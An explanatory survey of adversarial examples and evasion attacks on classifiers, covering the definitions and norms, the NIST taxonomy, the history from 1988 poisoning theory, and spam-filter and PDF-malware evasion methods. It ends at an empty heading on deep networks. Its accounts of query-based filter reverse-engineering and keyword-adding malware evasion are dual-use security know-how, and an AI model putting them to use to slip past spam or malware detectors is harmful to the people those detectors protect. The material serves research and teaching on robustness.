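# Adversarial examples: how small input changes make a trained classifier give the wrong answer

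## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true class has not changed. Feeding such an input to a trained model is called an evasion attack. Most of the well-known examples are photographs, and Athalye builds one with working code in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*. He starts with a photo of a cat that Inception v3, an image-recognition network with 1,000 categories, classifies correctly. He picks "guacamole" as an arbitrary wrong answer and uses an optimisation procedure to adjust the picture in 100 small steps. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the procedure may move each one by at most 2 from its original value.

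To a person, the result looks like the same photo of a cat. The network labels it guacamole with a probability of about 99%, calculated from the last error value Athalye prints, 0.0089. Rotating the picture by 22.5 degrees undid the effect, but a version made with a limit of 8 instead of 2 was still misclassified when rotated by up to 45 degrees.

### A classifier with four pixels

Inception v3 takes in 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each. A made-up classifier with four grey pixels, x₁ to x₄, is small enough to check by hand and has all the parts that the definitions need. Each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For every class the classifier computes a raw score, which researchers call a logit:

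- cat: 10(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)
- dog: 10(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + x₄)
- bird: 10(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄) − 6

The classifier gives the picture x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5) the logits 2, −2 and −6. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Here it gives 98.2% for cat, 1.8% for dog and 0.03% for bird. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, which is "cat". Suppose that this is correct.

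The loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier does on a given input. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the true class, so about 0.018 in this case. Training lowers the loss over many labelled pictures by adjusting the weights, the numbers that multiply the pixels. In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) describe how an attacker instead holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the same loss.

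The input gradient gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. For this picture it is roughly (−0.36, +0.37, −0.37, +0.36), so the attacker should darken pixels 1 and 3 and brighten pixels 2 and 4. Shifting each by 0.06 gives (0.54, 0.56, 0.54, 0.56), with logits of −0.4 for cat, 0.4 for dog and −6 for bird, and the classifier now labels the picture "dog" with 69% probability. The picture crosses the decision boundary, the surface on which the predicted class changes, at a shift of 0.05. The original 98% confidence did not prevent this, because confidence does not measure distance from the boundary. Multiplying all three logits by ten would make the original "cat" prediction almost certain without moving the boundary.

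### Two ways to state the problem

Write δ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered input and the original, C(x) for the class that the classifier outputs, and ‖δ‖ for some measure of the perturbation's size. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who coined the term "adversarial examples", asked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class t:

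minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ being a valid image.

If the attacker accepts any wrong class, the condition C(x + δ) = t becomes C(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the true class.

The other formulation fixes a budget ε, the largest size allowed, and asks for the worst perturbation within it:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Athalye made his cat image by solving a version of this problem in which the attacker chooses the wrong class. He maximised the probability of "guacamole" with a budget of ε = 2/255.

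Minimising the perturbation gives a distance for each input, while fixing a budget ε gives a success or a failure. Over a whole test set, the fixed-budget results give the robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model still gets right under a stated attack and budget. With perfect solutions the two methods would agree, because a misclassification exists within the budget exactly when the smallest perturbation that causes one is no larger than ε. However, raising the loss is only a proxy for changing the label. With k classes, a loss above ln k guarantees a wrong answer, because the true class then has less than 1/k of the probability and some other class must have more. A loss below ln 2 guarantees a right answer, and between these values the answer can be right or wrong.

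Nobody has a practical way to find the exact nearest adversarial example for deep networks in general. Szegedy and colleagues call this a hard problem and settle for an approximation, and most later attack algorithms are better approximations. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists at that distance, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, because the search may have been weak. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain that attacks give an upper bound on a network's robustness and only a proof gives a lower bound.

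### Measuring a perturbation

Most papers measure the size ‖δ‖ with one of three norms. L0 is the number of values changed. L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.

The perturbation that turned the four-pixel cat into a dog was δ = (−0.06, 0.06, −0.06, 0.06). Its L0 norm is 4, its L2 norm is √(4 × 0.0036) = 0.12, and its L-infinity norm is 0.06. Darkening the first pixel alone by 0.24 produces the same cat and dog logits, but the norms are 1, 0.24 and 0.24. The one-pixel attack is therefore a quarter of the size of the first by L0, twice the size by L2 and four times the size by L-infinity, so a budget is meaningful only if its norm is specified. Conventions for L0 also differ. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three values changes, whereas some earlier work counted each value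 separately, which can triple the L0 figure for the same picture.

### Any wrong answer, or one in particular

A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack may produce any wrong class. If the original picture shows a cat, every input that the classifier labels "bird" is also a wrong answer, so the nearest input labeled "bird" cannot be closer to the original than the nearest input with any wrong label. The distance an untargeted attack must cover is therefore the smallest of the distances for targeted attacks on each wrong class.

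In the four-pixel case the difference is large. A shift of just over 0.05 per pixel reaches "dog". To reach "bird", the attacker has to make the bird logit exceed both the cat and dog logits, and the smallest L-infinity shift that does this is just over 0.2. One such perturbation lies just beyond (0.1, 0.2, −0.2, −0.1), where all three logits are zero. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can therefore make this classifier give a wrong answer, but can't make it answer "bird". With only two classes the distinction disappears, because there is just one wrong answer.

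On a real network, targeted attacks also needed larger perturbations than untargeted ones, but the increase was modest. Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 photographs that Inception v3 had classified correctly, and every attack succeeded. The mean L2 size of the perturbations was 0.32 for untargeted attacks, 0.96 for an average target class and 2.22 for the least likely class. A perturbation of size 2.22, if spread evenly over the picture's 268,203 colour values, would change each value by about one level in 255. These results come from one older, undefended network, but they show that requiring a particular label need not make the perturbation visible.

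The word "targeted" has a second meaning that can confuse readers of older security papers. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) uses it for attacks aimed at particular inputs or users, as opposed to indiscriminate attacks. It calls an error "specific" if the attacker wants a particular wrong class and "generic" if any wrong class will do.

### When the attacker acts, and what the attacker knows

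In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, NIST AI 100-2e2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. It sorts attacks first by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training by inserting or modifying training examples, such as adding mislabelled pictures of cats, or by tampering with the model's parameters directly. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model as it is and alters an input after deployment, for example by uploading a doctored picture of a cat. Backdoor poisoning involves both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error.

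The taxonomy also sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the architecture and training data, and can therefore compute input gradients directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send it queries and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between, for example knowing the architecture but not the trained weights. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, made to test a system against the worst case. NIST's white-box category also includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows what defence is in place and designs the attack to defeat it.

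An attacker in a "black-box" setting may know more than the term suggests. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker who knows what a classifier is for already knows a good deal about it. If the classifier tells animals apart, it learned from pictures of those animals, and if it is a deep network for images, its input features are the pixels.

### The NIST definition

In the glossary, Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a machine-learning model at deployment time. This definition is broad because it doesn't require the change to be small or the true class to stay the same. Taken literally, it would cover a photo of a cat that someone has painted over until it shows a dog, if the model then calls it a horse.

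The chapter on evasion is narrower. There an adversarial example is a sample that the attacker can move into "an arbitrary class" of his or her choosing, in many cases by a very small change, and the authors add that in the image case people still recognise the original class. Read strictly, that wording makes every adversarial example a targeted one, yet a page later the same document allows for untargeted attacks as well. The definition at the head of this section keeps the condition that the glossary leaves out, because without an unchanged true class there may be no mistake to speak of. (The taxonomy also traces evasion attacks back to 1988, a date at odds with Biggio and Roli, who start the field in 2004.)

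### Why a norm is only a stand-in

A person has to judge whether a photo still shows a cat. No formula reproduces that judgement, so researchers use a norm instead. This is fairly safe if no pixel value changes by more than 2/255, because the picture almost certainly looks unchanged. But it fails as a general rule. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that closeness in a norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

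If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, it looks the same. But every value flips between 0 and 1, which is the largest possible change under any of the three norms. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight rotations and shifts in general, and adds that removing a few important edges can alter what people see even though the norm of the change is small. Changes with similar norms can also look very different. Moving every colour value in a 299 × 299 picture by 2/255 gives an L2 norm of about 4.1. Turning five black pixels white on a picture of a black cat is easy to spot, but gives a slightly smaller norm.

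Fairly little evidence supports the common use of pixel norms. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used such norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception well, and the rest gave no justification. Based on its experiments with human subjects, the study cautions against defining a "small change" by pixel norms or by three more elaborate measures, including distances computed from a deep network's internal representation.

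Deep-network distances are nonetheless the main alternative. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) sets the attacker's budget in LPIPS, a distance that compares the internal activations two images produce in a trained network and correlates well with human judgements of similarity. However, these distances rely on trained networks, which adversarial examples can fool. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) used imperceptible perturbations to reverse which of two images such metrics rated as closer to a third, while human opinion stayed the same.

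Pixel norms remain useful because anyone can compute them exactly and compare results under the same limit on the size of the change. They are of little use for predicting what an attacker outside the laboratory would do, since that attacker may have no reason to keep the change small. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers on security grounds to give at least one realistic situation in which those rules would apply.

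## What did the research of 1988 show?

Researchers disagree about when work on evasion attacks began. Vassilev and colleagues trace the earliest known cases to 1988, citing Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, and then list attacks on spam filters in 2004. The previous edition of their taxonomy, NIST (2024), gives both dates in almost the same words. Biggio and Roli call the 2004 spam-filter research the very first work in adversarial machine learning, to the best of their knowledge. They were correcting the many papers on deep networks that had treated 2014 as the start of the field.

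The 1988 paper is about poisoning, and its adversary never changes the inputs that the finished classifier receives. Network inversion, which neural-network researchers developed from 1986 onwards with no attacker in mind, is a closer technical precursor to today's evasion attacks.

### The learner and its adversary

Kearns and Li asked what fraction of bad examples a learning algorithm can tolerate. They presented a preliminary version of their paper at the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing in 1988. The statements and proofs discussed here are from the 1993 journal version.

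The 1988 research builds on a model of learning that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner has to discover an unknown rule that divides inputs into positive and negative ones, such as pictures with and without a cat. It can request examples of either kind, which arrive at random with probabilities it doesn't know. It then outputs a hypothesis, its own version of the rule. The learner succeeds if the probability that the hypothesis rejects a random positive example and the probability that it accepts a random negative one are both below a limit ε. (This ε is an error rate, unrelated to the perturbation budget that is also written ε.) The algorithm must succeed with high probability for every rule in a given class and every distribution of the examples.

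Kearns and Li credit the idea of malicious errors to Valiant's *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985). Each time the learner requests an example, there is a fixed probability β that an adversary chooses what it receives. The adversary knows the true rule, the probabilities of all the examples and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li first assume that the adversary can't predict the learner's future coin flips, but they add that their results hold without this assumption, even if the adversary can alter a fixed fraction of the sample in any way it likes.

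In Kearns and Li's model, corruption affects only the training examples. They measure the hypothesis on clean examples, drawn with the original probabilities, and they stress that they don't want the learner to "fit the noise".

The paper mentions errors from a teacher who occasionally makes a mistake and from equipment that garbles data in transmission. It calls these errors "malicious", but it isn't about computer security. Kearns and Li assume the worst case because such errors, even if rare, can corrupt the data in unpredictable ways, so any milder assumption would be hard to justify.

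### Two rules that produce the same data

Their first theorem shows that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the corrupted fraction β reaches ε/(1 + ε). Guaranteeing an error below 10% therefore requires β to be below 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%, and guaranteeing one below 1% requires β to be below about 0.99%. This limit holds regardless of the number of examples, the computing power or the type of hypothesis.

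The proof needs only two candidate rules and four points. Suppose, for illustration, that the points are pictures of a house cat, a lynx, a puma and a dog. Rule 1 counts the house cat and the lynx as cats, while rule 2 counts the house cat and the puma. Neither rule counts the dog as a cat.

Suppose ε is 10%. If rule 1 is true, a random positive example is the house cat 90% of the time and the lynx 10%, and a random negative example is the dog 90% of the time and the puma 10%. If rule 2 is true, the lynx and the puma swap places. Whenever a request goes wrong, the adversary returns the lynx or the puma, whichever belongs to the opposite class from the one requested. Under rule 1, for example, it presents the puma as a cat and the lynx as a non-cat.

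With β at 1/11, ten requests in every 110 go wrong on average. For 110 requests of each kind, the learner then receives the following:

| | If rule 1 is true | If rule 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, clean | 90 house cats, 10 lynxes | 90 house cats, 10 pumas |
| Positive, from the adversary | 10 pumas | 10 lynxes |
| **All positive examples** | 90 house cats, 10 lynxes, 10 pumas | 90 house cats, 10 lynxes, 10 pumas |
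| Negative, clean | 90 dogs, 10 pumas | 90 dogs, 10 lynxes |
| Negative, from the adversary | 10 lynxes | 10 pumas |
| **All negative examples** | 90 dogs, 10 lynxes, 10 pumas | 90 dogs, 10 lynxes, 10 pumas |

The counts are averages, but the underlying probabilities also match exactly, so the learner cannot determine which rule is true from any amount of data. No single hypothesis is good enough for both rules, because a good enough hypothesis must accept the lynx under rule 1 and reject it under rule 2. Misclassifying the lynx alone gives an error of 10%, which is not below the limit. A learner that succeeds 95% of the time under rule 1 therefore fails at least 95% of the time under rule 2.

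The formula comes from setting the two columns equal. The adversary's share of the examples, β, must equal the share of clean examples that show the disputed animal, (1 − β)ε. Solving β = (1 − β)ε gives β = ε/(1 + ε). If β is larger, the adversary can behave honestly part of the time to lower the effective rate to this value.

This adversary has to know the true rule, but it returns the same picture every time, so it needs neither heavy computation nor a view inside the learner. The powers it doesn't use here matter for the paper's positive results, because an algorithm that copes with an all-knowing adversary also copes with any weaker source of errors. The proof depends on the freedom to choose the probabilities, since the disputed pictures must make up exactly 10% of the clean examples. The ceiling therefore applies to guarantees that hold for every distribution, and a learner facing one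 particular distribution might do better.

### How much corruption is tolerable?

Random mistakes do far less damage than mistakes chosen by an adversary. Kearns and Li compare their model with one by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, in which a request still goes wrong with probability β but the learner then gets an ordinary random example from the other side. With the numbers above, the ten wrong positives under rule 1 would be nine dogs and one puma on average. The learner's positive examples would include ten lynxes for every puma under rule 1 and ten pumas for every lynx under rule 2, so a large enough sample would show which rule was correct. Angluin and Laird proved that, for some nontrivial classes of rules, efficient algorithms can tolerate random mistakes at any fixed rate below 50%. The limit for the same classes is about 9.1% when an adversary chooses the mistakes and the learner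 is allowed 10% error.

A learner can come fairly close to this ceiling. Kearns and Li show that if β is below ε/4, a hypothesis that disagrees with nearly as few examples as possible in a large enough sample is good with high probability. With an error limit of 10%, this covers corruption rates below 2.5%. For the finite classes of rules in the paper, the highest tolerable rate therefore lies between a quarter of ε and slightly less than ε.

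However, finding such a hypothesis by exhaustive search may take too long to be practical. One of the classes consists of rules such as "A and B and not C". Kearns and Li prove that if an efficient algorithm could get close to the best possible rate for this class, using hypotheses of the same form, it would also give a better approximation method for set cover, a long-studied optimisation problem.

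A learner that uses only positive examples tolerates much less corruption. For the same class of rules with *n* yes-or-no variables, the ceiling falls below ε/(n − 1), so with 101 variables and an error limit of 10%, even 0.1% corruption is too much. Kearns and Li show that an earlier positive-only algorithm, designed by Valiant, tolerates as much corruption as any algorithm of its kind can. Valiant had suspected that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates", and Kearns and Li describe some of their theorems as formal verification of that intuition.

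### Poisoning rather than evasion

By NIST's definitions, this work is about poisoning. The adversary in Kearns and Li acts during training, before there is a trained model to deceive. It can replace a training example with anything, so it doesn't have to stay close to an original input. In the proof, it only puts the wrong label on a genuine picture.

A deeper mismatch with evasion attacks lies in how Kearns and Li judge success. They point out that a hypothesis may safely "ignore" examples that are extremely unlikely to come up, because these contribute negligible error. An evasion attacker can look for exactly such inputs. Athalye's altered cat photo would practically never turn up in a random sample of photographs, so a classifier could misjudge it and every picture like it and still meet Kearns and Li's standard. Even a learner that received perfectly clean data and fully met this standard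 could be highly vulnerable to evasion.

Like research on evasion, the 1988 work involves a worst-case adversary with full knowledge. The adversary in Kearns and Li has a white-box attacker's view of the learner and also knows the true rule. In both cases, researchers ask how much damage such an adversary can do within a stated limit, which is a fraction of the training examples in Kearns and Li and the size of a perturbation in evasion research. Despite this similarity, the 1988 result is a theorem about corrupted training data, not an early evasion attack.

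Biggio and Roli's date of 2004 has a weakness too. They include attacks on training data in adversarial machine learning, so if theorems about a hypothetical adversary count as work in the field, Valiant in 1985 and Kearns and Li in 1988 came well before 2004. If only attacks on actual systems count, Vassilev and colleagues themselves date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, when researchers attacked software that generates signatures for detecting computer worms. Biggio and Roli also mention an earlier case of deceptive input, when fake fingerprints made of plastic-like materials fooled biometric recognition systems. For evasion attacks on trained classifiers, 2004 is still much the better of the two dates.

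### Running a network backwards

By 1988 some researchers were already using the main computation behind many modern evasion attacks, though for other purposes. Back-propagation is the usual way to calculate how a network's error changes with each weight during training. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, pointed out that the same calculation can be extended to the input. The weights stay fixed, the user chooses a desired output, and the algorithm adjusts the input in small steps until the network produces that output.

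Williams tried this on a very small relative of NETtalk, a network that converts text to speech. His version took three letters at a time as input and gave the sound of the middle one, out of nine possible sounds. He trained it on seven words, including "can", "car", "was" and "won", until its performance was essentially perfect. Then he froze the weights and ran the network backwards to get spellings from sounds. He set the unknown letters to a neutral value, typically 0.1, and chose a sound as the target. The algorithm made about 50 adjustments for each sound.

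The correct vowel often depended on a consonant that had not arrived yet, but once the consonant arrived, the correct vowel was clearly favoured in every run. Halfway through two of the runs, the most favoured letters spelled "wos", which was not one of the seven words. The algorithm searches for an input that produces the chosen output, but it cannot check whether that input makes sense.

Many different inputs can produce the same output, so the problem usually has no unique solution. Williams noted that one must either solve several such problems at once or look for solutions "nearest, in some sense, to a given starting point". The second option comes close to the later definition of an adversarial example. But it is a remark in the discussion at the end of the paper, and his algorithm doesn't measure or limit the distance from the starting point.

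Alexander Linden and Jörg Kindermann took up the same idea in Germany and published on it between 1988 and 1990. Their applications included experiments on handwritten digits. The abstract of their 1989 paper, *Inversion of multilayer nets*, describes a search for an input that minimises the squared difference between the network's output and a target. They acknowledge that the result depends on the starting point, and they propose the method as a way to examine networks and test their reliability. Their 1990 journal article is titled "Inversion of Neural Networks by Gradient Descent".

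A few years later the method was available in SNNS, a neural-network simulator from the University of Stuttgart. *The Algorithm* (1995), a page of its manual, gives the procedure:

1. Feed the network a uniform pattern and compute the output.
2. Propagate the difference between this output and the target back to the input layer, without changing any weights.
3. Move the input a small step in the direction that reduces the error.
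4. Repeat with the new input until the output is within a preset distance of the target.

The procedure measures only the distance between the two outputs. The four-pixel classifier from the first section shows why this matters. If the procedure starts with a uniform grey picture, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the target is "dog" with a probability of about 98%, it darkens pixels 1 and 3 and brightens pixels 2 and 4 by roughly 0.05 each, and the classifier answers "dog". The result isn't an adversarial example, because the original grey picture didn't show a cat or anything else.

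Inversion becomes an evasion attack when it starts from the cat picture (0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5). It reaches 98% for "dog" at about (0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6), a shift of 0.1 per pixel. That is twice the distance to the decision boundary, because inversion continues until the output reaches a chosen value, even after the predicted class has changed.

### Counterexamples near the class boundary

Linden came closest to describing adversarial examples in a Usenet post, *Re: Network Inversion* (Linden, 1992). In August 1992 someone in a group on neural networks had asked for papers on network inversion, and Linden replied with a short history and a list of references. He wrote that inversion makes it easy to generate "counterexamples", a point he attributed to his 1989 paper with Kindermann. The counterexamples lie very near the boundaries between classes. A person can label each one with the correct class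 and add it to the training set, which moves the boundary.

This resembles adversarial training, a later defence in which a model learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones. However, Linden needed a person to label every counterexample. Adversarial training can reuse existing labels, because each altered input starts from a labelled original and stays so close to it that the original label should still apply. In Linden's post, a counterexample only has to be close to the network's class boundary, so it may not be close to any real example with a known class.

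None of the uses in his history was an attempt to fool someone else's network. Several researchers trained a network to predict what a machine would do after a given action, then inverted it to find the action that would bring the machine closest to a goal. Linden and his colleagues applied this to tracking a target and to balancing a pole on a cart. Another group used inversion to choose which new examples to have labeled for training.

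One paper on the list, Rossen's *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks* (1990), proposed a way to choose among the many inputs that give the same output. It suggested computing one input directly, then finding a better one by minimising a function suited to the application. Linden doubted that a direct calculation was possible, because so many inputs can share an output. If the function to minimise had been the distance from a correctly classified picture, and the desired output a wrong class, Rossen's proposal would have been close to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed in 2013.

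Work on inversion therefore involved no attacker and no explicit requirement that the change to the input be as small as possible. The spam-filter research of 2004 began with an attacker, and the papers of 2013 used gradients to change the input and required those changes to be small.

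## How were spam filters and the first deep networks fooled?

Many spam filters of the early 2000s added up word weights. Words more common in spam than in legitimate mail had positive weights, words more common in legitimate mail had negative weights, and the filter blocked any message whose total was above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0 and a spam message scores 3.0. The spammer adds three words with weights of −1.2, −1.0 and −0.9. The score falls to −0.1, so the filter lets the message through with its sales pitch unchanged.

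Two words would not have been enough, because even the best two only lower the score to 0.8. To add as few words as possible, a spammer who knows the weights can start with the most negative and work up, without any search. In naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time, a word's weight is roughly the logarithm of how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, so a word with a weight of −1.2 is about 3.3 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. The filter learns these weights from mail that the spammer usually can't see.

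Graham (2003) wrote in *So Far, So Good*, a year after his essay "A Plan for Spam", that the only two ways past such a filter were to add good words or use fewer bad ones. Spammers were trying both without much success, and his own filtering rate was still over 99.7%.

### Finding the good words

At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, Yerazunis (2004), in *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*, discussed how to make spam filters more accurate. At the same conference, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote a filter called POPFile, explained how to beat them. According to a BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each time adding a fixed number of random words. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which helped him find the best words to add. Coding Horror's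 *POPFile vs. POPFile* summarizes his slides as saying that the evil filter beats the original filter if the spammer gets feedback about which messages arrive.

Feedback was not strictly necessary. In the mailing-list post *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported also looking at uncommon words found online near his email address. Around 40% of them were "pure ham", meaning strong signs of legitimate mail, although this approach worked less well than the first. He blamed the filters' naivety in accepting an innocent word wherever it appears in a message.

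But the good words differ between recipients. Another participant in the *spam classification breaker* thread noted that words such as "Berkshire" and "Marriott" might count as innocent in Graham-Cumming's mail but not in other people's. A spammer who writes to millions of people can't easily tune a message to each inbox.

### A game between filter and spammer

Later in 2004, *Adversarial Classification*, by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, described the contest between spammer and filter as a game. Each change to a message has a cost for the spammer, and a message that gets through the filter earns a reward. The spammer does best with the "minimum cost camouflage", the lowest-cost altered version that gets through, as long as its cost is less than the reward. In one experiment, each added word cost 1 and a delivered spam message earned 20, so the spammer could add about 20 words. When changes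 have different costs, finding the lowest-cost combination is a form of the knapsack problem, which has no known efficient exact solution. Dalvi and colleagues approximated it by rounding the word weights.

In response, the filter works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into exactly the message it received, and adds their probabilities to the evidence for spam. This can work because the spammer adds no more words than necessary, so removing any one of them would get the message caught again. In the example above, the disguised message scores −0.1, and removing any of the three added words would bring its score back above 0. A legitimate message that scores −5 would usually pass even with one of its words removed.

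Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the mildest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When the spammer added words, it missed all 481, while the filter that anticipated the spammer missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the filter that anticipated the spammer missed 164.

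This recovery depends on predicting the spammer's move exactly. Dalvi and colleagues assume that both players know each other's costs and rewards, which they admit is unlikely in practice. When they repeated the game, the filter's performance alternated between two levels instead of settling. Words that the spammer overused became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and then those words looked legitimate again.

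Real spammers could also make changes that the model didn't include. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where word-based filters couldn't read it. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, and the spammers then added noise patterns to obscure the text.

### How many test messages does a spammer need?

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit any other message to see what happens to it. There is also an ideal message xᵃ, the one the spammer would most like to send. The cost of sending x instead is

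a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵢ is the value of feature *i*, such as the presence of a word, and aᵢ is the price of changing it.

The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the lowest cost of any message that passes the filter. If the spammer in the opening example has no better words and each word has a cost of 1, the MAC is 3. Lowd and Meek call a family of filters "ACRE *k*-learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some algorithm always finds a passing message with a cost of at most *k* times the MAC. The number of queries the algorithm makes must grow at most polynomially with the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages.

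For linear filters whose features can take any numerical value, they prove that *k* can be 1 + ε for any ε above zero, so the attacker can get as close to the minimum as desired. The attacker changes the blocked message into the passing one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. With *n* features this takes at most *n* queries, and the last feature changed must have a non-zero weight. A binary search on that feature finds a message almost exactly on the decision boundary. The attacker then measures how far each other feature must move from there to flip the verdict, which gives its relative weight. Finally, the attacker returns to the ideal message and changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

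Words are harder for the spammer to exploit, because each word is either present or absent, so the spammer can't keep increasing the most effective one. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. But the spammer doesn't need to know this for every word. If all changes count equally, an efficient algorithm can always find a message that gets past the filter with changes totaling at most twice the MAC.

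The algorithm starts from the known passing message, which it treats as the ideal spam with many changes. It keeps undoing single changes, or replacing two changes with a different one, as long as the result still passes. When it can do neither, the message has at most twice as many changes as necessary. If a passing message existed with fewer than half as many changes, its most helpful change would achieve more than the two least helpful changes in the current message combined, so the algorithm could still replace those two with it. In the three-word example, it would therefore stop at six changes or fewer.

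In practice, the attack did better than its guarantee. Lowd and Meek trained two linear spam filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages, then ran 1,000 attacks on each filter with each of several word lists. When the attacker could choose from the 1,000 most common English words in the training data, the median attack on the naive Bayes filter changed 34 words and used about 25,000 queries. For the maximum-entropy filter, the medians were 12 words and about 10,000 queries. More than half of the attacks changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and none changed over 50% more.

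These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the filter's classification, which made up 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. Sending 10,000 or more test messages to an account is laborious, but Graham-Cumming had already done it. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the theory from linear filters to those in which one of the two classes occupies a convex region. Its algorithms don't need to reconstruct the boundary first.

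### Descending the classifier's score

Attacking classifiers with curved boundaries in general required a different method. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; posted online 2017) used gradient descent, which works on any classifier with a differentiable score. As in network inversion, the attacker keeps the model fixed and uses the gradient to change the input.

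Let g(x) be the score, with positive values meaning "malicious", and x⁰ the original malicious sample. The attacker minimises g(x) while keeping x within a distance d_max of x⁰. Each step moves the sample a fixed length in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If a step goes past the limit, the algorithm moves the sample back to the edge of the permitted region. Dalvi's spammer stopped as soon as a message passed, but Biggio and colleagues push the score as low as the limit allows, because a defender could shift the threshold slightly and catch a sample that barely passes.

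Descent can go wrong in two ways. It may reach a flat area where the score is still positive, or it may drift into a region far from any training data. The score there is more or less arbitrary, so an attacker who is working from an estimate of the real classifier can't rely on it. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards closeness to known legitimate samples, and minimise

g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

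The sum runs over *n* legitimate samples xᵢ. The function *k* is large when x is near xᵢ, *h* sets how quickly it falls off with distance, and λ sets the term's weight. They call this term the mimicry component.

They first demonstrated the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 grey pixels. They attacked a linear support vector machine, a common type of classifier, trained on 100 images to tell "3" from "7". The attacker could change the grey levels by a total of 5,000, or about 6.4 levels out of 255 per pixel if spread evenly. Without mimicry, the altered "3" looked only faintly like a "7", but the classifier reliably labelled it "7". With mimicry, it looked like a mixture of the two digits, which makes it a doubtful adversarial example because a person might no longer be sure that it shows a "3".

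The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The classifiers counted certain keywords in each file. Removing an embedded object can break a PDF, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts. Biggio and colleagues set each classifier to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake. At that setting, the linear classifier missed almost every malicious file after the attacker added only 5 to 10 keywords. Because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, the attack kept adding the most useful keyword, in most cases "/Linearized". Support vector machines with a curved boundary took somewhat more added keywords to fool. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits these experiments with showing for the first time that non-linear malware detectors could be vulnerable to evasion, contrary to an earlier report.

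Small neural networks with one hidden layer seemed much more robust, largely because the search got stuck. The network's output g comes from a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so its gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). If g is 0.999, that factor is about 0.001, so a step changes the output very little and the descent soon stops. The mimicry term gave the search a direction to follow even where the output was flat, and far more attacks succeeded.

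Biggio and colleagues also tested attackers who had never seen the trained model. These attackers collected 100 samples, had the target classifier label them, and trained their own substitute on the labeled samples. Without mimicry, attacks computed on the substitute were only slightly less successful than attacks with full knowledge.

### The first attacks on deep networks

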